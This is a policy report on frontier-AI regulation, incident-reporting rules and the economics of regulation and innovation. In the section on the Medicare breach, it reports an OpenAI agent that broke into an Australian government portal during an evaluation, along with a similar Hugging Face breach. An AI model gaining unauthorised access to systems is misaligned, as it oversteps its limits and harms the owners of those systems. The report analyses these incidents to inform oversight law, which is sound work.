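China has no single AI law. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, services offered to the public that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, companies do both before launch. Providers must keep out content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow it, and since September 2025 they have had to label what their systems generate. The 2023 measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering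 it to the public.

### How the rules protect people

The state laws' main benefit is that they make developers' safety promises enforceable. Several developers had safety frameworks before 2026 but could ignore or abandon them without legal consequences. In California a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty. Illinois developers will also have to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days and justify it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company can still weaken its safeguards, but competitors, journalists and its own staff will be able to see the change.

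Staff matter here because they know about problems that published documents don't mention. California and Illinois both protect employees who raise safety concerns, and Illinois requires confidential channels for doing so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The Illinois audits should help with problems that nobody reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have experience in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and developers must publish a redacted version of the findings. But the audits mainly check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company fully followed a weak framework.

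People outside those states benefit too. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Other governments have chosen the same approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

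The penalties are a weak deterrent in America and a serious one in Europe. New York's maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of what its legislature first approved, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in revenue about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, based on a year of revenue at that rate, would be about $1.2 billion. For a company that depends on investors and business customers, the publicity may matter more than the fine.

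### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then made the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. The portal holds aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

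Emails that the government later gave to parliament show that it learned of the breach weeks after OpenAI did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email arrived.

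On the public facts, probably no AI law required OpenAI to report the breach to anyone.

California's SB 53 was in force and applied to OpenAI, but it requires reports only of a "critical safety incident". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the kinds: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophe, a loss of control that results in injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Nobody was hurt in Australia and the damage was small, so only the last of these could apply. New York's version of that clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The Medicare agent got around an Australian website's controls, but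 nothing made public shows that it also deceived OpenAI.

If the breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery, until about 27 August, to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The law would not have required it to tell Australia. The New York and Illinois laws, neither of which was in force, set a 72-hour limit, which would have required a report to a state office by about 15 August.

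The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It defines these by their results, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reading some files on a statistics server in Australia hardly fits that definition. China's measures were irrelevant because OpenAI offers no public service there.

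Australia had no compulsory reporting rule of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report and would welcome a requirement to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who argued that governments should first enforce existing laws against breaking into computers. This is difficult because such offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI says it did not intend the agent's actions.

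OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to send the email. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, a law would have to require companies to monitor their own agents, or run the deadline from when a competent company should have noticed the breach.

The Australian government announced in November that it would make developers report cases in which AI does not behave as intended. It also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as "significant". The government wants to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 and may also change criminal law to punish serious failings by companies.

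### What the rules leave out

The agent in the Medicare case was a model used only inside the company, the kind that present laws cover least. A large developer must still send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, according to IRMI. But California's *SB 53* makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it releases that model. A company could therefore use its strongest model for months, perhaps to build the next one, before it had to publish anything about it.

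The EU has a similar gap for research. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent that reached a real government server over the open internet was being tested in those conditions. A developer could reply that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not include an accident during an evaluation. The definition does seem to favour the developer, even though an uncontrolled accident is more dangerous than a planned trial.

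Size thresholds can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. A new model with the same dangerous abilities would then fall outside all three state laws, though the EU's would still cover it. The thresholds will also catch more models as budgets grow. Analysts cited by Crowell expect the number of models above 10^26 to rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and by then many of these will be ordinary.

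The revenue threshold has a different weakness. A well-funded company with no product to sell, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2025, would not have to publish a framework in any of the three states, even if it trained the world's most capable model. It would still have to report critical incidents in California, where that duty also applies to smaller frontier developers.

Critics complain most about frameworks that companies write for themselves. A California Assembly analysis acknowledges that SB 53 sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This gives companies an incentive to promise little, so that they have few commitments to break. There is also no systematic way to check that companies keep their promises. California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions,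 according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Enforcing such standards would take far more skilled staff than these governments have. METR needed about two and a half people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company, even with that company's cooperation. The Commission's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, and their work ranged from frontier models to promoting AI in industry. California sends its reports to an office that mainly responds to fires and earthquakes. Governments need staff even to receive reports; OpenAI's email sat unread in Canberra for a day and a half.

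None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's kill-switch requirement and has no fixed testing regime. A developer that published an alarming risk assessment and released the model anyway would still have met its duty to disclose. The state could act only if the release broke the company's own framework or some other law. The EU and China can block a release, at least in their own markets.

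Industry proposals mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, according to a September paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A hiring program that rejects disabled applicants, for example, would not meet the threshold of 50 deaths. The EU's high-risk rules cover such programs, but the Omnibus postponed those rules by 16 months. Until they take effect, these applicants in Europe have to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

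### Why the state laws are light

California's lawmakers deliberately made SB 53 a light law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting it into practice, explains that they faced a dilemma because AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. The guide argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies know most about the technology, so they design the safeguards and disclose the results, and officials check them. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state. Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the final policy, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

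The Medicare breach is a problem for the argument that a light law is justified by what officials learn from it. SB 53 had been in force for almost six months, and its main purpose was to collect evidence, but it probably did not require anyone to report an agent hacking a foreign government's website. For the argument to hold, the law's definition of an incident has to include the cases officials would learn from.

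A much wider definition would also have drawbacks. OpenAI found the breach among billions of runs, and a duty to report everything an agent did wrong would send a small office more trivial cases than it could handle. A duty to report any unauthorised access to somebody else's computer would be narrower and easy to understand. It would have covered the Medicare case without limiting what OpenAI could build.

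Legislators who favour narrow laws also say that broad ones would burden harmless uses. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman from Florida, said in July that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", in support of a bill aimed at a handful of companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). This is a good argument for some threshold, since a hospital that adapts a small model to sort its letters poses no risk of catastrophe. But it doesn't justify the other gaps, because rules on internal use, outside testing or dangerous releases could apply to the same handful of companies without affecting the hospital.

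### What Congress might change

Three proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026 would close some of these gaps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
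|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

All three proposals would give the federal government the power to stop a release, which the states lack. MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's present practice into law. FRONTIER would do the least about frameworks that companies write for themselves. Its original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

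Bogen says that independent testers can't change what a company does unless regulators have further tools to back them up, and her paper warns that companies may gain undue influence over their testers.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on internal use, because the evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a government's portal, the government might then have a claim without proving that anyone intended the break-in. Regulators could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research.

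Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the proposed AI safety legislation, says companies now "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The proposal would require incident reports, but Congress has not yet settled the definition that would determine whether a case like Medicare counts.

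Similar wording has already weakened another bill. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it. For the same reasons, it would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach.

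The SAFE AI Act's largest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. The training compute of frontier models would rise about 11-fold over those 18 months if it grew fivefold a year.

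## Do rules reduce innovation?

Current AI laws mostly require developers to write documents, run tests and report accidents, and critics say even these duties slow innovation. Economists have studied rules in many other industries. They have good evidence of harm to small firms, weaker evidence about large ones and almost none about frontier models. Most studies count patents, new products, research spending or venture deals, none of which directly measures how fast the best models improve.

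### How rules can slow innovation or speed it up

Complying with a rule costs money, which leaves a company with a fixed budget less for research. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could recognise people, but gave up the project after working out what the EU's AI Act would require, including extra documentation, evidence on bias and security tests. Bonefeld-Dahl runs the trade group DigitalEurope and doesn't name the company, but the story is plausible.

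Rules can also delay a product while officials review it, and they can favour large companies, which spread the cost of the same paperwork over more sales. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review for Britain's Innovation and Research Caucus, cites a study of American and British drug companies from 1960 to 1980. Regulation made research less productive at the smaller firms, while the larger ones gained because they had fewer competitors. Companies may also postpone investment when they don't know what the rules will be.

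Rules can also help innovation by making customers trust a new product, or by setting one technical standard when companies can't agree. In the early 1990s Europe required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while the United States let several compete. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped to develop GSM, became world leaders in network equipment.

The economist Michael Porter went further in 1991 and argued that strict environmental rules can prompt firms to innovate. In the weak version of this Porter hypothesis, rules merely lead to some innovation that would not otherwise happen. In the strong version, the gains exceed the cost of compliance, so regulated firms end up more productive. In the narrow version, as Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah define it, rules encourage innovation more when they leave firms free to choose their methods.

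The weak version has much better support. One study in the review found that environmental rules in European countries between 1997 and 2009 led to more patents but did not change productivity. Another, of Britain from 2000 to 2006, found that strict environmental rules reduced investment in other kinds of innovation, a loss that a count of green patents alone would have missed.

Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a report for the think tank CERRE, say that hardly anyone has tested the Porter hypothesis on digital rules. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters. Meyers and de Streel conclude from the environmental research that innovation often rises and then falls as rules get stricter. A very weak rule creates paperwork without changing what firms do, and a very strict one drives them out of the market. Firms also need something better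 to switch to. Carbon prices worked partly because companies could turn to renewable energy and electric motors.

By that reasoning, a rule that made developers monitor their AI agents could lead to better monitoring, because developers already have methods they can improve. A rule that required proof that a model can never cause harm would probably just stop releases, because nobody knows how to prove that.

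### French firms with 49 employees

The most careful evidence that rules reduce innovation comes from French labour law. Many duties, such as setting up a works council, begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen reasoned that a firm just below this size has less reason to innovate, because a successful new product would make it grow past the threshold.

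Their data on French firms fit this prediction. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms normally innovate more when demand rises for reasons outside their control, but those just below the threshold respond much less. The three economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4 percent.

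The drop below the threshold is hard to explain any other way. The 5.4 percent estimate is less certain because it depends on the model. The harm was also limited to incremental innovation, as Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah note. A firm with a real breakthrough will grow far beyond 50 employees, so the extra duties make little difference to its decision.

The American state laws on AI also have a size threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company with $450 million might hesitate to grow past it. Anthropic is already far above the threshold, taking in $500 million about every three days at its third-quarter rate.

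### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited what companies may do with personal data since May 2018, is the well-studied law most similar to the AI Act. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in technology firms in the EU with investment in the United States and elsewhere, before and after May 2018. They found in a 2018 working paper that weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the comparison countries, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

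These are large effects, but the working paper covered only the first few months. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law. Others may have moved their money to American firms, in which case the comparison counts the same money twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States. Meyers and de Streel cite the published version of the study for the view that GDPR is why Europe has less venture capital than the United States. The study can't support that view, because the gap existed long before 2018.

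In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. In their model of the market, GDPR eventually reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

GDPR affected nearly every app at the same time, so the study mainly compares the store before and after the law. Anything else that changed in 2018, including Google's own rules for developers, could account for part of the fall. The loss would also matter less if few people used the apps that disappeared. But Janssen and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also means losing some future successes. *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*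 (Bentata and Bouzou, 2026), a note from a Canadian think tank, cites these figures as evidence that Europe fell behind the United States. The figures describe a store that serves both, so they can't show a gap between the two.

Company accounts show a similar difference by firm size. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings Institution essay by Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), cites a study of 61 countries. The study found that after GDPR took effect, firms that depended heavily on European customers saw profits fall by 8 percent on average and sales by 2 percent. Small technology firms had larger declines, while big IT service providers had no significant decline.

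Some firms also switched from radically new products to small improvements after GDPR. The French study found the reverse, with only small improvements declining. The likely reason is that French labour law makes growth expensive but doesn't restrict what a firm may sell, while a data law can forbid what makes a product new. The effect on breakthroughs therefore depends on what the rule restricts, and neither study can settle what the effect would be for AI.

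GDPR created demand for technology that protects privacy, as the Porter hypothesis would predict, but according to Meyers and de Streel, the United States became the leader in that technology. A rule can therefore prompt innovation but do little for the firms lawmakers wanted to help.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many users probably regained access.

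In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on more than 36,000 programmers and got a result that differs from the 50 percent figure. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither paper measures innovation. Programmers also relied on ChatGPT much less in 2023 than they rely on AI agents now, so a similar ban in 2026 would presumably do more damage to their work, but these data can't show how much.

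### Does regulation explain Europe's lower research spending?

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the studies of GDPR. In 2023 the United States spent 1.40 percentage points more of its output on research and development than the EU did. The paper attributes about 2 percent of gaps like this to the strictness of regulation.

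Their method, called a decomposition, splits a difference between two averages into parts:

Y(US) − Y(EU) = Σ βₖ × [Xₖ(US) − Xₖ(EU)] + unexplained part

Y is research spending as a percentage of economic output. Each Xₖ is a possible cause, such as public research funding, and βₖ is the change in Y that goes with a one-unit increase in Xₖ. Tomić and Dragičević estimated the βs using data from 33 countries for 2005 to 2023. The share for each possible cause is its term in the sum divided by the whole gap.

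| Factor | Share of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 43 to 59% |
| Mix of industries | 48% | 40 to 57% |
| Public research spending | 34% | 26 to 42% |
| Venture capital | 12% | 6 to 18% |
| Size of the integrated market | 8% | 2 to 14% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% | −4 to 10% |

The shares add up to about 155 percent. Tomić and Dragičević attribute this to overlap between the factors, but the terms in the equation above can't overlap, because whatever they don't explain goes into the last part. If they explain about 155 percent of the gap, the unexplained part must be about minus 55 percent. The model therefore predicts an American lead about 55 percent larger than the real one, which is a reason to distrust all the individual shares.

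The estimated β for strictness is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the safest reading is that this index has no visible connection with research spending. The sign of the estimate is also odd. It is slightly positive, which means stricter countries spend a little more on research. Regulation could then add to the American lead only if the index rated the United States as the stricter of the two, which is the reverse of the claim under test.

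The index itself is a larger problem. It is the OECD's measure of product market regulation, which covers things like state ownership and barriers to starting a business. It was not designed to measure the burden of GDPR or the AI Act. The OECD updates it only about every five years, so the analysis has little change over time to use.

Regulation may have caused some of the other factors. Europe's capital markets are fragmented partly because each country has its own insolvency, tax and securities law. If Jia, Jin and Wagman are right, GDPR reduced venture capital, and strict rules could also have kept Europe's technology industry small. The decomposition would count all of these effects in the other rows. The upper end of the interval for regulation, 10 percent of the gap, would be about €23 billion of research a year, given EU output of roughly €17 trillion.

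Tomić and Dragičević also compare patents before and after three sets of European rules. After GDPR, patents for privacy technology grew by 23 percent in the EU and 47 percent in the United States. Those with applicants from more than one country, or inventors from at least three, grew by 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević treat these patents as higher quality, but the filter may partly measure the growth of cooperation within Europe, since it includes a team from Paris, Munich and Milan but excludes one from Boston, Austin and Seattle.

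Another test compares the EU with an artificial EU built from a weighted mix of other economies. After GDPR, the EU's share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than expected, with a p-value of 0.25. The researchers call this insignificant, but the test ranks the EU among only twelve economies, so the p-value could not have been lower than one in twelve (0.083). That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test could not have found a significant effect however much harm GDPR had done.

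Their comparison for the AI Act is the least informative. It sets AI patents from 2016–2020 against those from 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law. Patents grew faster in Europe than in the United States, but no company had to comply with the Act at the time because the EU didn't adopt it until 2024.

The paper does rebut the crudest version of the complaint. None of the three sets of rules led to an outright fall in European patents or research spending, and the gap with the United States did not widen faster at any of the dates tested. The paper's 2 percent figure is not an estimate of the cost of AI rules.

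### Does uncertainty do more harm than strictness?

Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that unclear rules hold back innovation more than strict ones do. They find mixed evidence on regulation itself, but many studies showing that firms invest less when they can't predict the rules.

A firm might wait to invest until it knows what the rules will be. Suppose a project costs €100 million and will be worth €130 million under a mild rule or €80 million under a strict one. The two rules are equally likely, and legislators will decide in a year. Investing now brings an average profit of €5 million. If the firm waits, it can invest only if the rule is mild, for an average profit of €15 million, so it waits. If the project were certain to be worth €105 million, the average of the two cases, the firm would invest at once.

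The first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the devices that follow it, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish clear guidance. Part of the delay may come from the time it takes to check something new.

Still, it is easier to show that uncertainty does harm than that it does more harm than strictness. To compare the two, researchers would have to study a clear but strict rule and a vague but mild one in the same industry, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite no such comparison. One of the studies they cite is about uncertainty over monetary policy, not regulation. Uncertainty and strictness are also hard to separate, because a vague rule worries companies mainly when it might turn out to be strict.

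The AI Act has created a lot of uncertainty. Companies need detailed technical standards to know how to meet its rules for high-risk systems, and *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 in preparation. Most were due at the end of 2025 or early in 2026. Applying just one can take 6 to 12 months, and the rules were originally due to start in August 2026. Postponing them gives companies more time, but it also gives them a reason to put off preparing for the next European deadline, since that may move too.

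Frontier developers have less reason to wait than most firms. Suppose that, in the example, a competitor would take €25 million of the project's value during the year of delay. Waiting would then bring an average profit of only €2.5 million, so the company would invest now despite the uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI are in roughly this position, and their spending grew quickly in 2026 while Congress, the states and the White House disagreed about the rules.

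### The €31 billion estimate

The most quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which Mueller (2021) wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He put the cost at €31 billion over five years and said the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Five years later, the €31 billion figure still appeared in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article.

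Mueller took his numbers from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission. They imagined an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks needed to meet the proposed rules, such as checking training data and keeping records, and estimated the time for each. The total cost came to €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's value.

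They then multiplied this cost by the number of such systems implied by forecasts of AI investment. The result depends on which systems count and on how much of the work companies would do anyway. The table adds up their yearly European figures for 2021 to 2025, using the higher of their two market forecasts.

| What the total includes | Cost in the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, if companies did none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
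| Every AI system, minus work companies would do anyway | €24.2 billion |
| Only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk, minus that work | €2.4 billion |
| The same high-risk systems, with certification added | €4.4 billion |

Mueller's figure matches the top row. But *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the research institute that led the study, calls the €31 billion a gross exaggeration. It points out that the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk uses and that most companies already test their products to some extent. The €31 billion is about 13 times the study's estimate for compliance, or 7 times the estimate with certification included.

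The "almost 20 percent" figure seems to come from the same source. Even if compliance added 17 percent to the cost of every system, investment would not have to fall by that much, because a company might raise its budget, raise its prices or accept a lower profit.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller answers that his figure includes the cost of a quality-management system, a set of documented procedures that auditors check. Commission staff called including this cost misleading because most AI companies already have such a system. Mueller's answer doesn't explain the €31 billion, since the study's table gives that total without any quality-management costs. His stronger point is that the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The 10 percent was an assumption, and if the true share were 30 percent, the last two rows of the table would triple.

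Mueller's claim about small firms is also better supported. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, puts the cost for a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS objected that he had probably just added two of its numbers together, but Renda and colleagues print the sum themselves, as €401,450. Mueller left out that this is the top of the range for a firm with 100 employees and no quality-management system, in its first year. A firm of 50 that already has a quality-management system would pay between €159,000 and €202,000.

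Renda and colleagues' formula also shows why small firms complain most. These are their highest first-year costs for a firm that has one high-risk product and no quality-management system:

| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €237,000 | €237,000 |
| 10 | €252,000 | €25,000 |
| 50 | €319,000 | €6,400 |
| 100 | €401,000 | €4,000 |

Bentata and Bouzou cite the first and last rows as evidence that the Act favours large companies. It surely does, but the size of the difference follows from an assumption. Renda and colleagues had one expert's estimates for a firm of 100 people, and assumed that half of most set-up costs would be the same for a firm of any size.

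The study's cost estimate could also be too low. It values an hour of in-house work at €32, which most of the experts at its workshop thought unrealistic for AI specialists. It leaves out outside lawyers and the cost of reaching the market late. It also covers the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no provisions specific to frontier models.

Bonefeld-Dahl's article gives a newer DigitalEurope estimate of €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same figure, but as their upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, and their EU figure is €726 million. Bonefeld-Dahl cites a DigitalEurope briefing, so the match may be a coincidence. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody can check these forecasts against actual costs.

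### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

The 17 percent figure is for a system that costs €170,000. Most of the work behind that figure is reading rules, filling in forms and running tests, and this work doesn't grow in proportion to the compute used in training.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a large model trained with 10^26 operations, compared with €1.9 billion for chips and other hardware. Compliance made up 0.07 percent of the total investment in that model, and 1.34 percent for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

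The estimate is rough, and The Future Society wanted stricter rules than those then under discussion. It based the estimate on the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the other proposals, and assumed five extra people would spend three to five months on each model. It also charged the full price of the hardware to one model, although a developer can use the same chips to train several. If a model used up a tenth of the hardware's value, compliance would cost about 0.6 percent of the investment.

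But even much larger errors wouldn't change the conclusion. If the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would still be less than half a percent of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026.

The Future Society left out the compute used for safety tests, which could easily cost more than the staff. With training compute growing fivefold a year, tests that took 1 percent of a developer's compute would set it back by a little over two days.

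The finding that fixed costs drive out small firms applies poorly to frontier developers. The apps that left Google's store often had one developer and little revenue, whereas a frontier developer has thousands of staff and can hire more lawyers. The French result applies even less, because it depends on firms being close to a threshold. Both findings are still relevant to start-ups that build on frontier models, and losing many of these customers would reduce the revenue that pays for the next model.

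The studies of GDPR are more relevant to laws that restrict an input. A frontier developer can pay for any amount of paperwork, but if a law barred it from using a large part of its training data, it might not be able to buy a substitute. The estimates of compliance cost don't include this kind of loss.

Delay could also cost a company much more than paperwork. Suppose a regulator took eleven weeks to review each new model, as long as METR spent at Anthropic, and the model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent. At the third-quarter revenue rate, the delay would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion in sales, nearly a thousand times The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs.

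The review slows progress less if the company is allowed to use the model internally in the meantime, because it can then start on the next one straight away. Customers get every model eleven weeks later, but the models improve about as fast as before, apart from the effect of the lost revenue.

If the review must come before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, the delay could also slow research. For a developer that produces a new model every 26 weeks and needs each one to build the next, an eleven-week wait would stretch the cycle to 37 weeks and cut the pace by 30 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, but it would grow as AI did more of the research.

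None of the studies of apps, patents or labour law can quantify that effect. Developers could help by publishing the dates on which they finish training a model, begin using it internally and release it. Researchers could then compare the gaps between those dates before and after a law comes into force to see whether it caused delays.

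## Have governments or companies slowed AI so far?

In 2026 the American government took two of the most advanced models offline for 19 days, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and Anthropic postponed work on its next model. None of these delays has visibly changed how fast the best models improve. They were short, and some held up only customers, while the developer could keep building with the same model.

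### Chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that matches the H100's speed and has more memory. Officials had apparently concluded that the bans were pushing Chinese firms to develop their own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that selling them an older American chip could slow that work, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

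The rule that followed in January 2026 capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, barred sales that would reduce the production capacity available to those customers, and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 percent tariff, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. By 11 May the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese-linked companies, according to congressional figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

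China's chip shortage in late 2026 was partly a result of Beijing's own policy. Beijing restricts H200 imports because it wants companies to use domestic processors, and many of the chips never reached a Chinese data centre. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Together they had 40 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI site. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Nvidia then stopped its shipments without giving a reason.

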